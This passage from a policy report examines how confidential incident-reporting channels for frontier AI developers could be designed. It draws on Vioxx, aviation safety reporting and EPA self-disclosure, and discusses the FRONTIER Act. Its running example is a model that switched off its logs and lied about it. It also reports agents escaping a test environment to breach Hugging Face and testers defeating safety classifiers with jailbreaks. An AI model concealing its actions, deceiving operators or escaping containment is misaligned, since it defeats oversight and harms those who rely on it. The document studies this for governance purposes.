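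Psaty and Kronmal found that Merck's internal analysis of these deaths, which followed patients even after they stopped taking the drug, showed death rates of 3.2 per cent on Vioxx and 1.1 per cent on placebo. In July 2001 Merck gave the FDA a different analysis, limited to deaths during treatment or soon after, with rates of 2.7 and 1.6 per cent. Both methods are legitimate, but the analysis Merck sent made the difference look much smaller. A developer could do something similar by reporting the four bad runs as a share of five hundred runs across all its safety tests, which would lower the rate from 8 per cent to 0.8 per cent.

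Another trial report left out some of the patients who had died, according to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*. Merck wrote the first draft. The report's lead author, Jeffrey Lisse, had not seen all the data. He said later that he "went with the cardiovascular data that was presented to me".

Merck had denied wrongdoing two years before Psaty and Kronmal published their findings. Heinley (2006), writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, called any suggestion that it had acted improperly "simply false". Merck settled most of the American lawsuits in 2007 for $4.85 billion without admitting fault. In 2011 it agreed to plead guilty to a criminal charge and pay a fine of about $322 million, but the charge was for promoting Vioxx for a use the FDA had not yet approved, not for withholding data.

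Databases of reported cases did little to settle whether Vioxx caused heart attacks. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that heart-attack reports for Vioxx passed the threshold for a signal in the World Health Organization's database only in the last quarter of 2004, just after the drug was withdrawn. The measure, a more elaborate version of the reporting ratio, then rose from about 3 to 48 by the third quarter of 2006, when hardly anyone could still have been taking the drug. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports* found that heart attacks made up a large share of Vioxx reports in FDA data from the start, but that after a prominent trial raised concerns, the growth in reports came from lawyers rather than doctors. Trials settled the question because they compared patients on Vioxx with similar patients who were not taking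 it.

Lawsuits have exposed other old findings. In 2010, lawyers discovered a manufacturer's 1993 report on gadodiamide, a dye for medical scans, that described fibrosis (a build-up of scar tissue) in mice. The report came to light only because people had been hurt and could sue. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions* includes this among many cases in which companies or the FDA acted late.

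### Where AI differs

Drug regulators can count the harm they are looking for. Doctors largely agree on what a heart attack is, and regulators use a shared dictionary of medical terms, so they can add together cases from different countries. Even so, estimates of the total can differ widely. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* attributes about 10,000 American deaths to Vioxx, while *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* cites an estimate of 40,000 to 60,000. AI developers have no shared dictionary, so one might record the four bad runs as four deceptions, another as one software fault, and a third might not record them at all. OpenAI's count of more than 80 losses of control also lacks a shared definition.

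AI findings also often lack a comparison group. In an early trial of a drug for irregular heartbeats, nine patients died on the drug and one on placebo. The researchers attributed the difference to chance and did not publish it at the time. Drugs of the same class went on to cause perhaps 50,000 premature deaths a year in the United States during the 1980s, according to *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials*. That trial at least had a placebo group. The hypothetical developer could create a comparison by giving an earlier model the same fifty runs. But even if the earlier model never misbehaved, the result would not be conclusive. If the two models were equally likely to misbehave, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that all four bad runs came from the new one.

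A reporting ratio would be harder still to calculate. The calculation requires thousands of reports about widely used products, from people who mostly do not know each other. Reports about internal models would come from a few companies, each describing its own tests in its own way.

The licence is probably the biggest difference between drugs and frontier AI models. A drug company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, so it has to hand over trial results before it earns anything from the drug. The FDA refuses an application that contains no evidence of safety, so the company cannot conceal bad news by staying silent, which it can do in Dye's model. No American authority can withhold or withdraw a licence for a frontier model. The EU comes closer, because the European Commission can require a developer to withdraw a model from the market.

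But a licence has limits too. Merck sent the FDA the more reassuring analysis even though it had one to lose. The FDA also has good reason to hesitate before withdrawing a useful drug over late reports, since patients would lose it too. And a licence to sell AI models would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own engineers.

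## Does protection make companies report more?

Supporters of confidential channels claim that, if the same events happen, companies will report more of the serious ones, and report them sooner, when the law protects them for doing so. A rise in reports after a protection begins is weak evidence for this claim, because the number of reports depends on four things:

Reports = events × share that somebody notices × share of those that somebody reports × reports per event

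Suppose that 1,000 dangerous events happen in a year, people notice 500 of them, and the authority receives one report on each of 50 of those. If it receives 100 reports the next year, people may have become twice as willing to report, or twice as many events may have happened, people may have noticed more of them, or a new rule may have made two people report each one. People may also have started to report trivial events, or to file only because a report gives them immunity from a penalty.

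A good test would need a count of events that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to report, a fixed definition of a serious event, and a similar group of people without the protection. It would also need the date of each event and report, to show whether protected people reported sooner.

### Counting reports in aviation

Aviation has the longest record of protected reporting. Since April 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have been able to report safety problems to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. The system keeps reporters anonymous, restricts how their reports can be used, and gives them a safe harbour for inadvertent violations. It received about 400 reports a month in its early period, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. It now receives more than 10,000 in most months and has received more than 2.3 million in total, according to NASA's *50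 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

This growth is weak evidence about the effect of the protections. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020 because the pandemic grounded many flights, while the protections stayed the same. Filing has also become easier, since NASA now accepts reports online and receives many directly from airlines' own reporting programmes.

FAA figures show that detection and willingness to report can change at almost the same time. The FAA counted 1,234 incidents in 2009 in which aircraft flew too close together or broke other air-traffic guidelines, and 1,887 in 2010. The Durango Herald reported that this 53 per cent rise coincided with new rules that encouraged controllers to report incidents without fear of reprisals. The count then more than doubled, from 1,895 in 2011 to 4,394 in 2012, after the FAA finished installing a radar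 program that detects such incidents automatically. The 2010 rise is consistent with protection encouraging reports, but there was no comparison group, and the number of actual incidents may also have changed. AVweb's *Sharp Increase In Reported Near Misses* notes that government auditors doubted that new reporting methods explained all of the later increase.

The way an agency processes reports can also distort the count. After President Reagan fired most of the country's air traffic controllers in 1981, the FAA cited a falling number of near-collision reports as evidence that flying was still safe. A consumer group then used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the original reports from three regions and found many that had never reached the agency's database. Moore (1987) told Congress in *Aviation Safety* that the FAA later raised its 1984 total from 299 to 589. Under a public-records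 exemption like California's, the group could not have obtained those reports.

A system can also receive many reports that yield few serious findings. In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 safety alerts. Some alerts prevent accidents. In the late 1970s, for example, a pilot reported that controllers at Las Vegas had cleared him to descend to 3,500 feet at night in an area where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, so NASA warned the FAA, which changed its procedures. But in 1979 the FAA's regional directors unanimously told the agency's head that the system had given them no significant new information.

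Even honest reports can mislead about where the danger lies. Most of the hazardous near collisions that pilots reported in 1968 happened in busy airspace near large airports. But accident investigators found that most of that year's 38 collisions happened in quiet airspace at or near airports without controllers, according to the FAA chronology quoted in Get the Flick's *FAA History Lesson* (2007). NASA warns in *ASRS* that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of events.

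### Immunity and the choice of recipient

Changes in protections give somewhat better evidence. In 1968 the FAA suspected that fear of punishment was stopping pilots from reporting near collisions, so in its *Near Midair Collision Study* (1968) it promised to take no action against anyone involved in a reported near collision. The agency ended this immunity on 31 December 1971, as it announced in *Near Midair Collision Reporting* (1972).

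Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, writes that the FAA revoked the immunity after about a year, that reports then fell dramatically, and that the FAA abandoned the scheme. Such a fall would be strong evidence that immunity increases reporting, but he gives no figures, and his source is congressional hearings at which industry groups were defending a later immunity. He also gets the duration wrong, as the immunity lasted four years. The FAA said it ended the immunity because later reports had only confirmed what it had learned from the first year's.

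Britain had the same argument in 1971, when a minister told Parliament that there was no evidence that the prospect of discipline deterred pilots from reporting near collisions. Norman Tebbit, a member of Parliament, replied that controllers had told him it did (Hansard, 1971). The minister's statistics could not have settled the matter because they left out unreported events.

The FAA tried again in 1975 with a programme covering all kinds of safety problems. It offered immunity to the person who reported and to others involved, but pilots' organisations did not trust an agency that punished pilots to receive their reports, and few arrived. NASA took over in April 1976 with much the same immunity. The volume of reports rose about tenfold, according to Eisenbraun, who again relies on the hearings. Because the immunity changed little, this is aviation's best evidence that who receives the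 reports affects how much people report. However, the organisations that had opposed the FAA's version also agreed to recommend NASA's to their members, which may explain part of the increase.

In 1979 Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, tried to abolish the immunity. He told Congress that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and had been unable to bring another 116 because of the immunity. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that the FAA had failed to ask NASA in time whether a report existed in about 28 per cent of the halted cases.

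They compromised on a narrower immunity that protected only the person who filed, instead of everyone involved, and excluded people with a recent record of violations. NASA received about 17,000 reports in the first three years and about 280,000 in the next sixteen. This increase suggests that broad immunity was not essential. The new rule may itself have caused part of the rise, since two pilots who could once have been protected by one report now had to file separately.

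The system's two main protections are a safe harbour and a use restriction. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, the system's director, thought a reporting system could conceivably succeed without a safe harbour, but considered a use restriction essential. His view deserves weight because he ran the system for years. But the use restriction has always applied, so the system's history cannot show what would happen without one.

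### Pilots and companies

Many people who report to NASA have no penalty to escape. About 42 per cent of reports do not involve a violation, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. When a report does involve one, immunity removes much of what the pilot stands to lose. Pilots also have an unusually strong interest in safety because they are on board.

Judging by the economic models of withholding, immunity from a fine would not compensate an AI developer for a delayed product or for information that reached a competitor. NASA's *ASRS* warns that organisations may be tempted to suppress safety information if it makes them look bad or puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

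The accident that led to NASA's system shows that protecting people who report problems can get information to their company but no further. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction while approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. The crew reported the mistake to the company's new internal programme, which protected pilots who used it, and United warned its own pilots. No system existed for warning other airlines, and six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

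The reports that AI laws call for also differ from the ones aviation protects. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. Most of California's categories of critical safety incident require that someone was hurt, so they resemble those unprotected accidents. The aviation evidence is more relevant to near misses, such as the hypothetical developer's four bad runs, which California mostly doesn't require developers to report.

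In California, the closest equivalent to a pilot's report is a report from a developer's employee. Under the state's law, these reports go to the Attorney General, who also sues companies, or to a federal authority. This arrangement is closer to the FAA's 1975 programme than to NASA's, although an employee reporting an employer has less to fear from a prosecutor than a pilot reporting their own mistake.

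### Companies that report their own pollution

Environmental regulation is a closer comparison because the reporters are companies. Since 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has had an Audit Policy that reduces penalties for companies that find their own violations, report them promptly and correct them. A company normally still pays back any profit it made from the violation. The EPA waives the part of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness if the company found the violation through systematic checks, and otherwise cuts that part by 75 per cent. If a violation earned a company $50,000 and its seriousness added $200,000 to the penalty, the company would pay $250,000 without the policy. Under the policy, it would pay $50,000 if it found the violation through systematic checks and $100,000 if it didn't. The policy excludes repeated violations and those that cause serious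 harm.

Some states added protections of their own. Immunity laws reduced or removed state penalties for companies that disclosed what their audits had found. Privilege laws kept the audit documents out of legal proceedings.

In *Turning Themselves In*, published in a journal as *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel assembled a dataset of disclosures under the Audit Policy to study which facilities reported themselves. They found that a facility was more likely to do so if regulators had recently inspected it or taken enforcement action against it, if an EPA initiative had narrowly targeted it for extra scrutiny, or if it was large. They found some evidence that state immunity laws encouraged disclosure, but none that privilege laws did.

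The federal discount was available across the country, so it cannot explain why some facilities disclosed and others did not. This makes the result on inspections fairly persuasive. But regulators do not choose facilities at random, and the ones they inspect may have more violations to report. A recent inspection might also prompt managers to look for problems they would otherwise have missed, which would be useful too, but would mean that the inspection had increased what the company knew as well as its willingness to report.

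What these laws protect may explain why Short and Toffel found no effect of audit privilege on reporting. If a company can keep an audit out of court whether or not it tells the regulator what it found, the privilege encourages it to carry out audits but gives it little extra reason to disclose them. The banking rule, by contrast, preserves the privilege of a document that a bank hands to its supervisor. Short and Toffel's result therefore does not count against extending the banking rule to AI developers. It also does not prove that audit privilege had no effect.

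*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that disclosure also benefited companies, because regulators moved enforcement resources away from facilities that voluntarily disclosed violations. Facilities that disclosed and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that they deserved the lighter treatment.

An earlier version of the research, quoted in Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008), reported more limited results. It found strong evidence of these effects among facilities with clean records, but no evidence among those with a history of problems. A regulator that eases scrutiny after every disclosure may therefore reward some companies that do not improve. An AI agency would struggle to tell the two groups apart because frontier developers have hardly any compliance history.

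### Reports of medical errors

Doctors have reason to fear that reports of their own mistakes will be used in court. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) described lawsuits as a substantial deterrent to reporting and examined how the law could protect voluntary reports from discovery. American veterans' hospitals later adopted a version of NASA's reporting system, and federal law protects reports made to it from discovery. *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* credits this protection and the resources of NASA and the veterans' department with enabling the model to grow.

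None of this measures how many more errors doctors reported because of the protection. Some specialists also doubt that the model suits hospitals. A post on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog argues that medicine was wrong to embrace incident reporting without question, although it credits such reporting with a central role in aviation safety. The medical evidence therefore offers a plausible explanation of why people stay silent, but it is not a good test of whether protection leads them to report more.

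### What AI developers have shared

Cal OES's first annual incident figures, due in 2027, will not show whether the public-records exemption made developers more candid, because the exemption and the duty to report began at the same time.

There may also be too few reports to tell whether protection increases reporting. Suppose that developers together filed an average of two incident reports a year, then filed four in the year after the state added a protection. Even if the protection had no effect, the chance of four or more reports that year would be about one in seven.

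Developers have shown outside testers a lot under confidentiality terms. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Anthropic and OpenAI gave UK AISI and CAISI unpublished versions of the classifiers that screen their models' conversations. The testers got past them with coded messages and "universal jailbreaks", methods that defeat a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the results to strengthen their defences. Anthropic also let David Rein, a METR researcher, spend three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors its internal agents, and he found several new vulnerabilities.

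These examples fit the claim that companies are more open with people who cannot punish them, since none of these testers can fine a developer or block a product. But the companies chose to take part, so those with the most to hide may have stayed away. A developer that gives testers access to look for unknown flaws might also still not report a flaw its own staff had found.

Companies also share information with one another through an exchange run by the Frontier Model Forum, whose participants are Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum calls the first year's results promising and says the exchange has led to concrete improvements in safety and security, but it does not say how many reports were shared or describe any particular case. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether members have exchanged embarrassing findings about their own models or mainly information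 about attackers, which a company can share with much less harm to itself.

The Forum is more specific about what deters its members. It lists penalties, lawsuits, the loss of a competitive advantage and legal uncertainty about what companies may share. It also warns that if taking part in an exchange could oblige companies to report to a regulator, they "will rationally limit what they share". This is plausible, and the Forum knows the companies well. But they would also benefit from narrower reporting duties, so the warning partly reflects what they want from legislators. Removing these deterrents might not be enough to make companies share more, since participation in the US government's cyber-threat service fell even while strong legal protections were in force.

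### Lawsuits after admissions

Reynard observed that the possible consequences of admitting a mistake often prevent investigators from establishing the facts of an air accident. California's lawsuit against OpenAI, which uses a figure the company gave to state investigators, could similarly discourage AI developers from sharing information with governments. It is too early to tell from the public record whether it has. Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI disclosed their own break-ins by early August 2026, more than three months before the state sued, so their disclosures do not show that developers will keep reporting despite such lawsuits.

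In September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors, according to the Associated Press. The suit should have little bearing on confidential reports to Cal OES or CAISI, because a developer that reports its own finding to a government makes no agreement with a competitor.

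Protection could have more effect on exchanges between companies. If one developer told others that it had paused training because a model had deceived its engineers, and the others then paused too, a plaintiff might present the exchange as evidence that they had agreed to pause. The Frontier Model Forum designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law and limits it to safety and security. Those limits should help in court, but a company would still have to pay for its defence and might have to hand over internal messages in discovery. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to share technical details of a flaw but not its planned response.

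### The chance of being caught

A safe harbour is worth most to people who expect the authorities to find out anyway. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude knows that controllers may have seen it on radar. Bond told Congress that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error, so a pilot could not count on others to stay silent. Inspectors had recently visited many of the facilities that reported their own violations to the EPA. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, which discusses later work by Short and Toffel, also concludes that surveillance does more than threats to make companies keep their promises to police themselves.

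The evidence is strongest for a limited safe harbour combined with a real chance of detection. Evidence from aviation also supports having one body receive reports and another enforce the rules. It suggests that restricting how reports can be used helps people trust the channel, though nobody has tested that restriction on its own. The environmental studies found no benefit from audit privilege, and none of the research described here isolates the effect of a public-records exemption, which is the main protection California offers.

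None of these studies includes a frontier developer, so applying them to the hypothetical company requires some guesswork. But silence is more likely from the company than from the pilots and factories, because no radar recorded its four bad runs and no inspector has visited. It therefore has little reason to expect the penalty that a safe harbour would protect it from.

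## How should a channel be designed so that bad news passes through it?

Legislators can change several of the conditions that give developers reason to stay silent. The most detailed attempt so far is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive confidential reports, and would stop states from imposing their own reporting duties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws among those the bill targets. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the bill as pending in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills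 Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

### What should trigger a report?

In most cases, California requires a report only after a death or injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops that condition for theft of model weights and loss of control, and gives developers 72 hours to report once they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The bill does not define loss of control. If forbidden internet access counts, OpenAI would have had until about 29 May to report what its agents were doing, six weeks before they entered Hugging Face. The company might also have had to report each of the more than 80 losses of control that California says it later disclosed. But the bill uses California's definition of deception, which exempts tests designed to elicit it, so the hypothetical developer's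 four bad runs could still go unreported.

The Frontier Model Forum wants reporting definitions tied to concrete thresholds or kinds of harm, because companies will interpret vague definitions differently and their reports won't be comparable. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) also recommended starting with a small set of harms and revising it based on the reports received. However, a definition so narrow that it produces almost no reports gives officials little evidence for revising it.

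A model's capabilities could instead trigger a report. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill that would require reports of dangerous capabilities. Officials could then learn about a dangerous capability before anyone was hurt, but only if the developer had tested for it. A list of reportable capabilities might also leave out a tendency to hide things from operators.

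Arnold and Llerena prefer a more open test, based on what is most likely to change how the government or the public understands a risk. They would include findings that are unexpected, that point to advanced abilities in fields such as biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. The four bad runs would probably qualify. But whether a finding is unexpected depends on what the developer expected. If a developer's last three models had all switched off their logs, it could say that it expected the fourth to do the same.

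A fixed calendar avoids arguments about whether a report is due, because one is due whatever has happened. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's view that regular reports also remove the pressure to rush an assessment before a release. The drawback is delay, since a finding made the day after a quarterly report would wait three months. Developers might also start sending much the same text each time.

Arnold and Llerena would keep some reporting of individual events, with light duties for a broad range of events and heavier duties for a narrower range. If a full report would get in the way of fixing the problem, the company could send a simple notice first and the details later. This would address one of the Forum's complaints, that short deadlines produce unreliable reports when companies have to explain the cause before they know it.

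### How much should developers have to test?

A company that has to report its assessments can avoid bad news by making fewer of them. Kolt and colleagues warned of this in 2024, and Arnold and Llerena's remedy is a legal minimum for what an assessment must include. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide this remedy. It would require large developers to send a summary of "an assessment" every three months, which suggests that they have to make one, whereas California's duty covers "any assessment" that a developer has made.

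A minimum testing requirement is useful only if it specifies how rare a behaviour the tests should be able to find. If a model misbehaves in 8 per cent of runs, testers need 36 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the misbehaviour at least once, but if the rate is 1 per cent, they need 299.

The main objection is that nobody yet knows which tests to require. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, points out that the blueprint's evaluations and audits rely on methods that do not yet exist. A fixed list of tests would also let developers train their models to pass them. A rule could avoid part of this problem by requiring developers to register each safety test before running it, as drug companies register clinical trials. The developer would choose its own tests but could not quietly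 drop one that went badly.

In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI wrote on LinkedIn that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). Its proposal would require developers to monitor frontier models continuously during training and evaluation for potentially serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, and to strengthen their cybersecurity throughout development. The company had lobbied against SB 53 the year before (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*).

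Requiring a developer to monitor its models makes it harder for the developer to avoid learning what they do. But monitoring leads to reports only if the law also requires developers to report what they find. Under SB 53's current definitions, OpenAI could have detected everything its agents did in May and still argued that it was not required to report any of it.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest exempting developers from some reporting duties if they carry out verifiable tests before releasing a model and publish a summary of the results. This would encourage testing, but the companies that knew most about their models would then have the least duty to report what happened later.

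### Who should receive the report?

Kolt and colleagues listed four things a government recipient needs: the ability to protect secrets, technical skill, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Each obvious candidate lacks at least one. An emergency office such as Cal OES can coordinate the response to a disaster but has no particular expertise in AI. A technical institute such as CAISI or UK AISI can understand a finding but cannot order a developer to do anything. An independent body modelled on NASA's reporting system may win more trust, but it has to persuade somebody else to act.

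Security agencies are good at keeping secrets, though they may want to use the dangerous abilities they hear about. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarises a bill that would have the Energy Department, which already guards nuclear secrets, offer classified testing of AI systems. Classification would protect the results from competitors but make it harder to warn other developers about a fault their models might share.

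The FRONTIER Act would give the Under Secretary technical duties but leave the most drastic power to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement. The Secretary would also appoint the Under Secretary, so the Under Secretary's office would not be very independent.

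Kolt and colleagues also considered sending different findings to different agencies, such as cybersecurity findings to a cybersecurity agency. There is no obvious specialist agency for the four bad runs, so this arrangement would need a default recipient.

### What should protect a developer that reports?

The FRONTIER Act gives outside assessors more protection than it gives the developers they examine. A licensed assessor is immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it assessed, while a developer that reports gets no privilege rule, use restriction or safe harbour. The bill's public-records exemption covers the assessors' reports but does not mention incident reports or internal-use summaries. Officials would probably have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information to withhold those. State attorneys general could choose to receive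 the reports, and could sue developers that broke the reporting rules.

The bill would, however, make silence much more expensive, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for each day a violation continues. In the earlier example, which assumed a 10 per cent chance of discovery, reporting became cheaper than staying silent once the fine passed $350 million. A developer that concealed a reportable finding for a year could face a fine that large, although a court might impose far less.

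Kolt and colleagues proposed combining safe harbours with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. For a voluntary scheme, they suggested that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith. Someone would have to judge whether a developer was acting in good faith, and the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue.

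Critics fear that safe harbours will excuse companies that harm people. Legislators could reduce that risk by protecting the report but not the conduct it describes, as Congress did for reports of cyberattacks.

### Should officials be able to inspect?

Arnold and Llerena want governments to have investigative powers, because officials often cannot know what to ask until something has gone wrong. After the Hugging Face breach, for example, officials would have wanted to know how hard the test environment was to escape, what the models had been told to do, and whether staff had seen similar incidents before. SB 53's short statement does not have to answer any of these questions. Arnold and Llerena add that under voluntary reporting, a company that offers information attracts more scrutiny than one that does not.

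The FRONTIER Act would rely mainly on private inspectors. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Under Secretary. The organisation could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, including models in internal use. At least every six months, it would send a report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, with a signed statement that it had omitted nothing material. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time.

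An assessor with this access would probably see the record of the four bad runs, but might not treat the runs as a deficiency. Under the bill, risk reduction is adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a very useful model could meet the standard even though it had lied about its logs. Smaller developers would need only an annual audit of whether they had followed their own frameworks.

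Inspection also increases the number of people who know a company's secrets. The bill lets developers impose security rules on assessors, but the rules must be narrowly tailored, and assessors must describe any material limits on what they could see.

### Who else should learn of the report, and when?

Arnold and Llerena argue that governments should share a company's report with whoever can use it, since most of the work is done once the report exists. Bommasani and colleagues suggest letting agencies pass anonymised findings to other developers that could benefit. Kolt and colleagues would share findings only with developers that contribute their own, to discourage free-riding. This might exclude a new company that has little to contribute but badly needs the warnings.

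Wider sharing also raises the risk of a leak. The FRONTIER Act provides for sharing reports with state attorneys general but has no procedure for warning other developers.

From 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress and the President an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year. With so few developers, such a summary tends to be either uninformative or revealing. Congress would learn almost nothing from a statement that five companies had three incidents between them, while a description of the models involved could identify their developers.

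Bommasani and colleagues think policy should often prioritize public disclosure, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice a technology's harms. They argue that developers can publish general information about a risk without endangering security, and that only the details of a specific flaw need to wait until someone has had time to fix it. By this standard, the hypothetical developer could announce that its model had disabled a log but withhold the commands the model used.

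The FRONTIER Act would put some of this into practice. A very large developer would have to publish a redacted copy of each regular assessment within 30 days. If a federal or state official thought a redaction was too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it. Researchers and journalists could not request a review.

### Where developers and critics agree

Developers and their critics agree that a channel needs to protect trade secrets and that its recipient needs enough expertise to understand the reports. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not give a government the capacity to act on them. Arnold and Llerena similarly object to reports that sit in a state agency with little authority.

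Agreement on outside audits is also growing. In September 2026, OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

The two sides still disagree about near misses. The Forum would leave these mostly to voluntary sharing, while Arnold and Llerena want developers to report them. They also disagree about federal power. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought the June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. That draft would have overridden state laws for three years, while the July bill sets no time limit. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft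 that would also override state laws but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

### Do established companies want rules that burden their rivals?

OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 raises the suspicion that it wants to make life harder for competitors. In a post quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI said that stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and required considerable computing power. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, said that large companies might be able to absorb such costs when their competitors could not. A monitoring system that cost $50 million a year, for example, would take 0.1 per cent of revenue at a company that earned $50 billion and 10 per cent at one that earned $500 million.

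The FRONTIER Act's sponsors reply that the bill concentrates on the largest developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Its most expensive duty, continuing assessment by a licensed organisation, applies only to very large developers. California legislators could also limit a monitoring duty to large developers, which would show whether OpenAI still supported it when smaller rivals were exempt.

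The charge is weaker against reporting duties, because a short notice costs a small company little. Established companies may have more to gain from a single national standard. In its August post, OpenAI called its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could later form the basis of a federal law. If that law displaced the state rules, as the FRONTIER Act would, OpenAI and its rivals would all have fewer regulators to deal with.

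A company's self-interest is a reason to examine a proposal carefully, not to reject it. The Hugging Face breach had also given OpenAI good evidence that monitoring was needed.

### One finding under three designs

Suppose again that the developer finds its unreleased model hiding its actions in four of fifty runs, and that nobody has been hurt.

In the first design, developers must report to a state emergency office within 15 days, but only if somebody has died or been injured. Nobody has, so the company has nothing to report. Its managers can repair the model or keep using it to write code, and officials can't intervene because they don't know about the problem. At the end of the year, the office announces that it received no reports, which a reader could easily take as good news.

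The second design is a confidential quarterly assessment. A technical agency requires the company to run a logging test at least fifty times on each internal model and to report the results, good or bad. The company therefore has to report the four runs. It could call them software faults, but the agency's inspectors may read the logs and question the engineers, and an inspector who read the model's replies would see that the model had given a false explanation.

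Inspections don't have to be very thorough to affect the company's decision. Suppose inspectors have a 5 per cent chance each quarter of finding a result the company left out. If we include the original 10 per cent chance of discovery by other means, the chance of being caught within a year is about 27 per cent. With the earlier figures, silence would then cost the company about $80 million and reporting $65 million. The agency could demand more tests or, if the law allowed, restrict the model's use. But the public would not hear about the finding, or know if the agency failed to act on it.

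In the third design, an independent body with no power to punish accepts reports from companies and their staff, removes the names and publishes warnings. Reporting is voluntary, so an engineer who believes the model is deceptive might file a report while a manager who blames a badly built test might not. If the body receives a report, it can warn that a developer's model switched off its log and lied about it, so that other companies can check their own models. However, a regulator cannot restrict the model without knowing whose it is. The anonymity is also weak, because with six frontier developers even a random guess would be right one time in six.

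| Design | Is the finding reported? | Who can act? | What does the public learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm-triggered report to a state office | No | Only the company | That there were no reported incidents |
| Periodic confidential assessment with inspection | Yes, unless the company breaks the law | The company and the agency | Nothing, or a figure for the whole industry |
| Anonymised report to an independent body | Only if somebody volunteers it | The company and other developers | What happened, but not where |

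The second design is the most likely to get this finding to someone who can act on it. The third would be a useful addition because it could warn other developers. Emergencies would still need a report triggered by harm. Aviation combines compulsory accident reports, government inspectors and an anonymous channel. The FRONTIER Act combines incident reports with private inspectors but has no independent body to receive anonymous reports.

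### Does secrecy breed capture?

Regulatory capture occurs when officials come to serve the industry they oversee. A confidential channel makes capture more likely, because officials hear mainly from the companies, may hope to work for them later, and face little criticism for leniency that nobody can see. Secrecy can also hide regulators' ordinary hesitation, as it did in the supervision of Silicon Valley Bank. Four safeguards could help, though each has a weakness.

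**Legislative access.** Under the FRONTIER Act, congressional committees would receive every emergency order within three days and a report twice a year on how the emergency power was used. They would not automatically see reports the Secretary did not act on. This gap matters because a captured regulator is more likely to do too little than too much. Congress could fix this by letting committee staff read all reports that had gone unanswered for, say, six months. However, legislators depend on campaign donations, some of which come from the industry.

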